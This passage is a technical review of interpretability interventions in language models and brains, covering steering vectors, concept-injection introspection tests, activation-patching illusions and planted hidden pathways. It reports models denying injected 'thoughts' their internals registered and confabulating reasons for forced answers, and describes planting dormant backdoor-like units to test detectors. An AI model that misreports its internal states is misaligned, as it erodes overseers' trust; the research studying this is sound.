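where v is the steering vector and α is its strength. A negative α pushes the other way. The experimenter usually makes the change in the residual stream at one layer.

The most common way to find v is to run the model on contrasting prompts and subtract:

v = average h with the concept − average h without it

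In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, for example, Lindsey (2026) made a vector for capital letters by subtracting the activations on an ordinary prompt from those on a prompt in capitals. A vector made this way contains everything that differs between the two sets of prompts. If a vector for politeness is made from polite prompts that are also longer than the rude ones, it will partly be a vector for length.

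A sparse autoencoder can supply vectors without contrasting prompts. It is a small network that researchers train to rebuild activations from a large set of candidate features, only a few of which should be active at once:

f = ReLU(Eh + b)

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

E and b convert the activation into a list of feature strengths, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each d is a fixed vector, as is c. If feature 17 is active mainly on texts about bread, a researcher can use d₁₇ as a steering vector for bread. Steering can test the label "bread", which comes from a correlation.

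### Dose and response

Suppose a model must answer yes or no, and its later layers compute the logit difference m as a weighted sum of the activation, w · h. After steering,

m = w · h + α(w · v)

and the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−m)). If w · h is −3 and w · v is 2, the results are:

| Strength α | Logit difference | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% |
| 1 | −1 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 73% |
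| 3 | 3 | 95% |

Each step adds 2 to the logit difference, but the second step raises the probability by 46 percentage points and the others by only 22 each. An experimenter who tested only α = 1 would think the vector was fairly weak. The monkeys' choices follow the same S-shaped curve, with the current in place of the vector.

In a real model, the logit difference changes linearly with steering strength only over a limited range, because later layers' responses to the added vector can have thresholds. At high strengths the output becomes incoherent, partly because the model is in a state it never enters by itself. Researchers have to find a steering vector's useful range of strengths by trial.

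### Driving a behaviour and using a direction

Many vectors can produce the same change in behaviour. If the logit difference is the dot product of the activation with w = (1, 0), adding either (1, 0) or (1, 5) to the activation raises the logit difference by 1, because the second coordinate does not affect the answer. Successful steering shows that an experimenter can drive the behaviour by adding a direction. As with patching, showing that the model uses that direction on its own also requires evidence from its ordinary states and from removing the direction.

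The most basic control is to add random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, a random direction typically has an overlap of about 1/64 with any given direction, because 64 is the square root of 4,096. In the simple model above, a random vector would typically have to be 64 times as long as one pointing along w to have the same effect. If random vectors of the same length work as well as the steering vector, the behaviour is probably a response to disturbance in general. A steering vector that works better than random ones may still be mislabelled, and comparing it with vectors for other concepts is a harder test.

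Researchers should also test the vector on prompts they did not use to make it, since it may reflect quirks of the original set. A third control is to measure side effects on other abilities, because a vector that stops a model from giving dangerous instructions is less impressive if it also stops the model from giving recipes.

### How reliable steering is

Steering can fail on many prompts even when its average effect is positive. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) therefore measures the share of prompts on which steering moves the logit difference the wrong way. Suppose a vector raises the logit difference by 2 on seven prompts and lowers it by 1 on three. The average change is +1.1, even though steering backfired on 30% of the prompts. The paper also measures how the average logit difference changes across seven steering strengths from −1.5 to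 1.5, which is more informative than testing a single strength.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) cites a series of evaluations, several from 2025, in which adding a vector often made text less fluent and less varied, and had unstable effects on other behaviour. Steering is useful for experiments, where researchers can measure such failures, but a vector that works on average may fail on a particular prompt.

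### Steering along a curve

Some of the trouble may come from moving in a straight line. In the model Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for the seven days of the week lie roughly on a circle in calendar order. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through these points and compared two ways of moving from one day to another:

straight: h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

along the curve: h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

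Here t runs from 0 to 1, h₀ and h₁ are the activations for the two days, u₀ and u₁ are their positions along the curve, and s converts a position into an activation. The second method is called manifold steering, after the mathematical term for a curve or surface of this kind.

If the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday are 154° apart, so the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre and at least 0.8 from every day. The midpoint along the circle is between Tuesday and Wednesday, about 0.45 from each.

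Steering along the curve moved the model's preferred answer through the days in order, while steering along the straight line made it jump between days that are not neighbours. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, an account of the work by Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the team is based, shows the straight path producing words that aren't days. The team also measured how far the answers differed from the model's ordinary pattern of answers. The score for weekdays was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line, and for people's ages it was 5.21 and 13.49.

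These results make a good case for manifold steering as a method of control. Wurgaft and colleagues also describe the curve as a core part of the model's representation, which is harder to establish. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the model uses the positions between two days. If it did, a point halfway from Wednesday to Thursday might stand for late on Wednesday. They took unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and steered the state of the weekday halfway to the next or previous day. This changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, and a random vector of the same size changed it by less than 0.03 hours. But a vector of that size along the direction that separates early from late times moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

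The model therefore represents the time of day, but mostly in a direction that points off the circle. When Gupta and colleagues subtracted the influence of the surrounding text, the activations for weekdays in excerpts from web pages formed seven clusters. They also found that steering close to the output changed the answers smoothly, while steering in an early layer changed them in steps. Weekdays are discrete, so a concept that varies continuously, such as colour, might give a different result.

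Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that, to find the month six months after August, the same model adds 6 and 8 in base ten to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It doesn't count around a circle, even though it arranges the months in one. This is another reason for caution, because the shape of a representation can be a good guide for steering even if the model doesn't calculate with it.

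### Asking a model whether it notices

Penfield could ask his patients what they noticed. Lindsey did something similar with language models in experiments that Anthropic published in 2025. Lindsey told a model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, added the vector for a word such as "bread", and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, detected the injection and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

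The model sometimes reported an injection before its text had mentioned the concept, so it could not have inferred this from its own words. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that the injected vectors did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions, which is evidence against a general bias towards answering yes. Random vectors produced detections only when they were larger than the most effective concept vectors, and even then in only 9 of 100 trials. Another test checked whether the vector only made the model more likely to talk about the injected concept, with claiming to detect a thought as the easiest way to do so. The prompt invited the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and it still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials.

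Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, repeated the experiment with open models, including Gemma 3 27B. They tested Gemma before and after post-training, the stage that turns a predictor of text into an assistant. They also tested a version from which they had removed a direction associated with refusing requests.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Claims of detection with an injection | Claims without one |
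|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | about 40% | 42.3% |
| After post-training | 10.8% | 0% |
| After post-training, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The first row shows why false alarms matter. A hit rate of 40% looks impressive until one sees that the model makes the same claim just as often when nothing has happened. The ability to tell the two cases apart appeared with training on pairs of better and worse answers. The last row suggests that ordinary post-training also teaches the model to deny having detected anything. (The figures in the last two rows are for a moderate injection strength.)

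Macar and colleagues also tested whether detection depends on a single "yes" direction. If it did, a vector v and its opposite, −v, could not both push the model towards "yes". They made such vectors from pairs of concepts that the model often detected, and in 23.3% of pairs both v and −v led the model to report a detection. In the mechanism they describe, features that respond to disturbances in many directions suppress later features that would otherwise produce a "no".

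Macar and colleagues found largely separate mechanisms for detecting an injection and identifying the injected concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports that models can detect an injection without reliably identifying the concept, and that they tend to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". A correct "yes" is therefore evidence that the model registered a disturbance, but weak evidence that it can access the content of its states.

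A model that fails to report an injection may still carry a trace of it. In *Latent Introspection*, a model denied injections in its answers even though its residual stream carried clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection might work in AI raised its sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Training can also create the ability to report injections. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) raised a small model's accuracy at reporting injected concepts from 0.4% to 85%, but such training might not make a model any better at describing its ordinary states.

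### A workspace of reportable words

In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the internal states that a model can report. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, draws on global workspace theory. According to this theory, most brain processing is unconscious and happens in specialised systems, but a small amount of information enters a shared workspace that many systems can read, and this is the information people can talk about and reason with.

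The researchers began with the effect that a small change in an activation has on the words a model will produce. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts, and over all later positions in each text, to get a matrix J for each layer. If w is the direction in the last layer that raises the score of a word, the corresponding direction in the earlier layer is

v = Jᵀw

Moving the activation along v makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. The team used "J-space" for the activations that can be built from a small number of these vectors, typically no more than 25. The J-space part accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

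The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the component for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", and it answered "rugby". In a larger test with many categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. The researchers then split each ordinary concept vector, made with Lindsey's method, into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part contained 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part scaled to the same size.

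Some of that difference is built into the method, because the researchers chose the J-space vectors for their effect on words. Swaps that affect reasoning are more informative. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model misidentified the language of a Spanish passage and gave the franc as the currency used before the euro, but it kept writing in fluent Spanish. It must have had other information about the language that the swap did not affect. Removing the strongest J-space components also left most basic abilities intact but impaired performance on tasks that need flexible reasoning. Unlike steering alone, this removal experiment provides evidence that the model normally uses these states.

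Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that swapping conscious contents "remains a dream for neuroscientists". Both helped develop the global workspace theory of the brain, and they consider the result a landmark. They also point out that information enters the human workspace in a sudden, all-or-nothing way, which the study has not fully demonstrated in the model. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

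### Patients' reports and models' reports

When Penfield's electrode moved a patient's hand, the patient would typically say, "I didn't do that. You did." Lindsey forced a model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. Like Penfield's patients, the model normally disowned the response, calling it an accident. But if Lindsey had added the vector for "bread" to the model's activations before the forced answer, the model often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Adding the vector after the answer did not have this effect. The model's claim to have meant the word therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, and the experimenter could induce a false claim by changing that state.

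A patient's remark about a moving hand is weaker evidence of access to an internal state, because the patient can see and feel the hand move without having intended it. The case of the woman who kept hearing a tune is closer to concept injection, since nothing outside her brain revealed what she heard. Models also had more help than the patients, because their prompt described the kind of event to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised an injected concept.

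Researchers can check a model's report more easily than a patient's. Lindsey knew that a vector came from prompts about bread, so he could mark "bread" as correct. Penfield did not know what stimulating a point in the temporal lobe would produce until the patient told him, so he could test whether a report was repeatable but not whether it was accurate. However, a model may give the correct word without noticing anything, because a vector for "bread" already makes it more likely to say "bread". The yes-or-no question, with its false-alarm rate, is therefore a better test of whether the model noticed anything than the word it names.

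## When a disturbance creates states the system never enters by itself

A steering vector that is too strong makes a model produce nonsense, so the researcher can see that something has gone wrong. There is no such sign when a perturbation produces the predicted behaviour through a mechanism that the undisturbed system never uses. The experiment then shows that the perturbation can cause the behaviour, but not how the system normally produces it.

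The risk arises when a perturbation takes a system outside its natural range, the set of internal states it enters on its ordinary inputs. Training shapes what a network does within that range, and its behaviour elsewhere is largely a by-product.

### Mixing two natural states

A patched state is assembled from natural states, so it may seem that it must be natural too. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a simple geometric argument against this. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius r around the origin. One input produces the state (r, 0) and another produces (0, r). Copying the first neuron's value from one run into the other gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

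√(r² + r²) = r√2

or about 1.41r. Each neuron has a value that it also takes on ordinary inputs, but the combination never occurs. With enough patches this is bound to happen, unless the natural states fill a box whose sides are parallel to the neurons' axes.

Grant and colleagues also examined three methods in real models: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns what direction to swap. All three produced states that differed measurably from natural ones.

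Such a departure is often harmless, though that depends partly on the claim being made. If the next layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v doesn't affect a claim about the layer's output. It could still mislead someone studying the contributions of individual weights.

Grant and colleagues call a departure "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. In one of their examples, a state of four numbers feeds three units:

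unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs A if the values of its units add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. The experimenter subtracts the average B state from the average A state, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds this vector to each of the two B states.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
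|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) plus the vector | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) plus the vector | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The vector changes both answers to A. In the last row, it does so through unit 1, which also produces A naturally. In the row above, it does so only through unit 3, which is silent in all four natural states. An experimenter who recorded only the answers would count both as successes.

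Unnatural activity can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues gave the network a third answer, C, which a context signal can trigger. In the natural states, the signal must exceed a threshold of at least 1.25 to trigger C. Once the vector has activated unit 3, a signal above 0.75 is enough. Tests with signals weaker than that would not reveal the change.

### A direction that works without being used

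Patching along a single direction can go wrong in a similar way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the hidden state is (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is always 0. Only the third passes x to the output.

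If we now patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the patch adds the component of the difference between the two states along that direction. The states differ by (4, 0, 4), so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and the state becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for input 5, even though the patch did not change the third unit. The size of the patch came from the difference in the disconnected unit, but the patch affected the output only through the dormant unit.

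Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, in the task about Mary and John. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers in later layers use this signal. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributed little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction in that MLP's hidden neurons and another in the residual stream just after it. The table gives the share of the logit difference that each patch removed. A share above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

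| Patch | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

(For the residual stream, "disconnected" means the part that the three name movers' queries cannot read.)

The direction in the residual stream passes both checks, while the one in the MLP loses most of its effect. The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected from its output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones. They therefore expect to find such directions in most unused MLPs that lie between two communicating components.

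Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and consider the evidence for it in real models weak. The patch in the MLP changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would treat as a failure to find anything. Their own experiments gave almost the same figure, and about 70% in the residual stream, so the two groups agree on the measurement but disagree on its interpretation. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so a component matters if patching it removes half of the logit difference, even if the answer stays the same.

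A second experiment made GPT-2 XL give the wrong city for a landmark. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted to and tested on the same single pair of facts, so it might only make the model give the donor's answer. This is a strong objection, because a direction that represents a landmark's location should work for other landmarks too.

They also argue that removing the disconnected part can make a genuine direction look illusory. In the three-unit network, raising the third unit by 2 while lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so even the third unit's direction has a disconnected part. Patching along the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, but only if the remainder is left at its reduced length. At that length the illusory direction gives 2.6, and if both remainders are rescaled to length 1, both give 5. Either way, the check cannot identify the illusory direction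 in the toy network, whose output depends on only one direction. The evidence from GPT-2 is better, because its MLP writes in 768 dimensions and patching the whole MLP also failed.

### Planting hidden pathways

In an ordinary model, no one knows which interventions succeed by the wrong route, so there is no answer key for testing a detection method. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created one by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Pythia, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each planted unit computes

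a = max(0, u · x − b)

where x is the input to an MLP layer and u is a direction. The researchers set b above the largest value of u · x on any of their prompts, so the unit stays silent and the model's answers don't change. An intervention that pushes x further along u activates it.

The researchers planted 24 units at a time. The units wrote directly to the residual stream in one version, drove one existing neuron in another, and drove 64 in a third. In the hardest version, the units drove 128 neurons but kept each within its natural range, so only the combination was unnatural.

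The models had to choose between "he" and "she" or between a singular and a plural verb. Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions, including whole-state patches, average-difference vectors and DAS, with some in unmodified models for comparison. When an intervention succeeded, they checked whether the answer flipped back with the planted units switched off. If it did, the intervention had succeeded by the wrong route, through those units.

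A patched state's distance from the natural ones was a poor warning sign of wrong-route successes in Liu and Chen's tests. They measured the distance to the nearest natural state, and to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest. They then calculated how often a wrong-route success was farther away than a genuine one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For "he" and "she", both measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the wrong-route successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones. For verbs, neither measure scored above 0.62.

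Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking disturbance was often enough to change the answer through a planted pathway, while genuine successes needed larger changes. A large distance from the natural states is also an unreliable warning, because that distance can lie along directions that later layers ignore.

Software presented in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) already uses distance to assess patches in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. It labels a patch pernicious if the patch has a large effect and is far from natural states in Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much those states vary in each direction. Liu and Chen's scores for this distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82, depending on the model and task. Adding the size of the effect would probably not help much, since a genuine success also has a large effect. Liu and Chen did not test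 reward models, but their results are a reason not to rely on such labels.

### Testing the later layers

Liu and Chen's alternative examines what happens after the intervention. They first record the range of each later MLP neuron in ordinary runs that end in the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the intervention while forcing every one of these neurons to stay within its range, and calculate

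HPC = (m − m′) / M

HPC stands for Hidden-Pathway Contribution. The margin m is the logit difference in favour of the chosen answer, m′ is the same margin with the neurons restricted, and M is the typical margin in ordinary runs. Negative HPC values count as zero. If restricting the neurons lowers the margin from 3 to −1 and the typical margin is 4, HPC is 1, which means that unnatural activity gave the chosen answer as much support as it has in a typical ordinary run.

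This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 for the three easier versions, on the same scale from guessing (0.5) to perfect (1). Planted units that write directly to the stream are almost guaranteed a high score, because their natural range is zero and the restriction switches them off.

The test was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its own range, and it scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. The disc example shows why, since the state (r, r) is unnatural even though each neuron is within its range. Liu and Chen therefore tried moving each layer's state to a surface fitted through nearby natural states before restricting the neurons. This raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 for both Pythia models and for verbs in Qwen. For "he" and "she", it was still only 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2.

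Training a direction increases the danger, because training tends to find whichever route changes the answer most easily. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the easier kinds of pathway, 81 to 100% of its successes with "he" and "she" depended mainly on planted units. For verbs, where the natural signal is strong, the figure was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 17 to 76% in the larger models. So a high success rate, the evidence that Wu and colleagues found missing in GPT-2's MLP, does not guarantee that the direction uses the right route.

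### How often it happens in ordinary models

Planted pathways show what can go wrong, but not how often. Liu and Chen counted successful interventions with an HPC above 1 in the four unmodified models. For whole-state patches, average differences and DAS, the share was at most 0.8% in any model and task.

They also looked for suspect successes by preventing DAS from using the direction it would normally find and the directions in which the states vary most. With only one of these high-variance directions excluded, none of the restricted search's 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B had an HPC above 1. In Qwen, however, 49 of 154 successes with verbs and 10 of 71 with "he" and "she" had an HPC above 1. These successes are only suspect, because an unmodified model has no planted units to switch off, and restricting neurons can trigger self-repair.

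The low rate elsewhere is reassuring about only one kind of hidden pathway. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94% of the easier kinds of wrong-route success, but at most 2.6% of those that kept each neuron within its range. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a route through attention heads. Liu and Chen intervened in the residual stream, so their results don't establish how common illusory directions are inside MLPs.

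### Keeping interventions within range

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because at a given token no earlier signal can bypass it. Grant and colleagues advise researchers to report departures from the natural range and to repeat an intervention in many contexts. Manifold steering tries to prevent such departures by moving the state along a curve fitted through natural states.

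Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the intended content. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to the natural ones without making the interventions less accurate. In small artificial tasks, directions trained with a similar penalty worked better on new classes. But the penalty reduces distance at the patched layer, and Liu and Chen found that this distance is a poor guide to the route.

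Liu and Chen instead penalised unusual activity in later layers. In GPT-2, at least 98.5% of "he" and "she" successes depended on the easier planted pathways without the penalty. With it, under 5% did, and the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they barred DAS from the directions the model really uses, the penalty made success rarer, but 92–100% of the remaining successes still depended on planted units. The penalty seems to steer training towards the natural route if one is available, but it doesn't make every remaining success trustworthy.

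### Unnatural activity in the brain

Brain stimulation probably pushes activity outside its natural range more often than patching does. A magnetic pulse makes many neighbouring neurons fire together, whatever their normal roles. Optogenetics, which uses light to control neurons given a light-sensitive protein, can target one type of cell but still tends to drive all the cells it reaches at the same time. *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations* suggests that even artificially induced spikes in single neurons typically depart from the brain's usual dynamics.

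Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, compare the experimenter to a Martian who can move any atom in a clock. The Martian would learn little by moving atoms at random, and more by moving all the atoms of a cogwheel together so that it turns. They argue that experimenters should likewise push groups of neurons into patterns that those neurons produce naturally.

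Jazayeri and Afraz acknowledge that such a pattern is natural only for the chosen neurons. The rest of the brain has not changed to match, so the overall state is still new. This is the disc argument again, and it applies equally to activation patching. Changing one part alone cannot guarantee that the whole system stays within its natural range.

The brain's layout sometimes makes the effect of stimulation more natural. Neurons in a column of area MT tend to become active together, so a current that excites them all roughly imitates their response to real motion. This may be why Salzman and colleagues could shift monkeys' judgments so predictably. But stimulating V1 makes people see unfamiliar flashes of light, which suggests that the pattern of activity is unnatural. Strong stimulation there still makes animals look towards the corresponding place, so a sensible response doesn't prove that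 the state is natural.

A perturbation outside the natural range is especially hard to interpret when it has no effect. The area may be irrelevant to the behaviour, or the experimenter may have failed to reproduce the pattern of activity through which the area works. Jazayeri and Afraz describe a mouse experiment in which silencing the premotor cortex on one side did not disrupt the activity that prepares a movement. Silencing both sides did, even after the researchers allowed for the larger volume of silenced tissue. Apparently, each side can compensate for the other. The same problem weakens the evidence from a double dissociation. If activating a type of cell with light changes one behaviour but not another, the cells may still contribute to the second behaviour through a pattern that the light did not reproduce.

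Jazayeri and Afraz are more optimistic about positive results. If an unnatural perturbation changes behaviour selectively, they take this as a sign that the neurons carry the relevant signal and that the perturbation's unnatural part didn't matter. The planted pathways are a reason for caution, because a selective and correctly predicted change can also come from a pathway that is normally inactive.

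In *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues (2024) found a way to estimate what unnatural activity looks like to the animal. They trained two monkeys to look at a picture and report when light stimulated about a cubic millimetre of inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. Software then altered the pictures over many rounds, keeping the changes that the monkeys mistook for stimulation. The final pictures fooled them about 70% of the time.

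Image-recognition software rated only 3 of 20 such pictures as natural. Shahbazi and colleagues conclude that stimulation usually pushed the cortex out of its natural range but occasionally produced a meaningful change, such as a dog sticking out its tongue. They inferred this from the pictures because they could not record the neurons. The effect of stimulating the same spot also depended on what the monkey was looking at, so whether a stimulus is natural probably depends on the activity already present.

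Experimenters could check this more directly by recording the stimulated neurons and the areas they project to, and comparing their activity with responses to real sights or sounds. They could then adjust the stimulation to make the activity more like those responses. *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* describes delivering patterns within the natural range as an emerging challenge. Liu and Chen's test would be even harder to carry out, because it would require holding every downstream neuron within its usual range while the animal performs the task.

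## Measuring how a disturbance spreads through an artificial network

Most experiments on artificial networks measure how a disturbance changes the model's answer. A few instead record how the disturbance spreads through the network, much as researchers do in brains with TMS and EEG. Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, but they have to decide what to calculate from the recordings. Any formula will produce a number for any network, so the number is informative only if it changes when the structure it is supposed to measure is missing.

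### A complexity index for artificial agents

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, adapted PCI to agents, small programs that act in a grid of squares. In each episode, an agent saw two cues, crossed an empty room and then had to report both. Phua trained the agents to imitate a program that always acted correctly, and compared three designs:

- The feedforward agent chooses each action from what it currently sees and has no memory.
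- The recurrent agent has a memory of 64 numbers, which it updates at every step.
- The workspace agent also has four memory slots of 16 numbers each, and chooses its actions from the contents of all four. Phua based it on global workspace theory.

Phua injected a pulse of noise into the workspace, recorded the states that followed and converted them to ones and zeros. The score is the size of this binary record after Lempel-Ziv compression, averaged over 20 trained copies of each agent.

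| Agent | Complexity score |
|---|---|
| Feedforward | 0.84 |
| Recurrent | 0.78 |
| Workspace | 0.33 |

One might expect the workspace agent to score highest, because its parts share information through the workspace. It scored lowest by a wide margin.

Phua's main explanation is redundancy. When many units depend on one shared signal, they respond alike, and a compression algorithm has to describe their response only once. In the toy matrix of 32 sources and 32 moments, a separate coin toss for every entry gave a score of about 1. If we toss coins for one source and copy its row to the other 31, the score falls to about 0.1, although the sources are now as tightly coupled as they could be. PCI is meant to give uniform responses a low score, as it did for the strong pulse during deep sleep. The result is surprising only if we expect shared information alone to produce a high score.

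Phua also suggests that the bottleneck pulls disturbed states back to a few typical patterns. This fits poorly with the paper's finding that noise only 4% as large as the workspace signal cut the agent's accuracy from 100% to 75%. A more plausible suggestion is that the simpler agents behave erratically, which makes their activity hard to compress. When the cues reached only the workspace, these agents chose the right action on about 15% of steps, compared with 91% for the workspace agent.

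The method may have added to the difference. The feedforward agent had the highest score, even though it has no memory and a pulse can affect its later activity only by changing its action and therefore its next input. Phua's procedure also lacks the averaging and the statistical test that keep random activity out of the human index. The two simpler agents have no workspace, so the pulse must have been applied, and the response measured, somewhere else in them.

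Phua concludes that the complexity of internal activity is not comparable across architectures. Before using such a score to measure integration, researchers should find out which pulses and readouts rank artificial systems as theory predicts. This limitation doesn't count against PCI in people, where researchers compare similar brains in different states. A closer artificial equivalent would compare the same agent in different states, for example with its workspace at full and reduced strength.

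### Two other measures from brain research

Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, calculated an index from the activity of GPT-2 medium while it generated 256 tokens. The index combines how long fluctuations persist with how much the synchrony among 128 recorded units varies. The index was higher when the intact model worked on reasoning problems than when it repeated a word, and higher than after the researchers removed attention heads or added noise to the weights.

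Part of this result comes from the formula, which scores a persistence value of 0.7 highest because that value is typical of EEG in awake people. The position of the damage is a bigger problem. Ugail and Howard damaged blocks 20 to 23 of the model but recorded from blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10. Signals in a transformer don't travel from later layers to earlier ones, so the damage could affect the recorded units only through the text, when the model processed the words it had just generated. The index may reflect a change in the text rather than in how the network processes it.

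Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, looked for the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information that global workspace theory predicts. Rahbar disturbed only the input, by masking some of its tokens, and trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations to detect, for example, whether a sentence was grammatical. An S-shaped curve then described how accuracy rises with the layer number ℓ:

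accuracy = low + (high − low) / (1 + e^(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

The index is β, the steepness of the curve. It averaged 130.0 in nine models that use attention and 68.7 in two Mamba models, which instead carry information forward in a running memory. When Rahbar shuffled the labels the classifiers had to learn, β fell from 113.1 to 11.8, so the curves reflect information in the activations.

They are doubtful evidence of ignition. In people, the sudden change occurs as a stimulus gets stronger, whereas this curve describes a change with depth. Rahbar also predicted that β would rise with input strength, and it did not. By the paper's formula, accuracy climbs from 10% to 90% of its range within 4.39/β layers. That is 0.03 layers for the attention models and 0.06 for Mamba, too small a difference to detect with one measurement per layer. If depth instead runs from 0 to 1, the two figures correspond to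 about one and two layers of a 32-layer model. Of the fits, 23% hit the maximum value that Rahbar allowed.

### Returning to the original path

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, disturbed the residual stream directly and followed where it went. They recorded the stream of Llama 3.1 8B twice in each of its 32 layers, and found the two directions in which its states varied most across texts and layers. These directions define a plane in which the state traces a path from the first layer to the last. At a chosen layer, the researchers replaced the state of the last token with

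x = μ + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂

where μ is the average state, v₁ and v₂ are the two directions, and z₁ and z₂ come from a grid of typically 10 by 10 points. They did this for a single prompt and plotted the next 12 recorded positions.

After a disturbance at layer 7, 15 or 23, the network's state tended to return towards its original path. After a disturbance at layer 0, it often ended up far from that path, and after one at layer 31 it ended up even further away, though almost no layers remain at that point to correct it.

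A displacement in the residual stream persists unless later layers write something that cancels it, because each layer adds to what is already there. Such cancellation is plausible, given that Patrawala and colleagues found successive layers partly cancelling each other in intact models. But the replacement also erased everything outside the plane, which is 4,094 of the state's 4,096 dimensions. Later attention heads could recover some of that information from earlier tokens. A return within the plane shows that the state reached a typical position for its layer, but it doesn't show that the model recovered what it had been computing.

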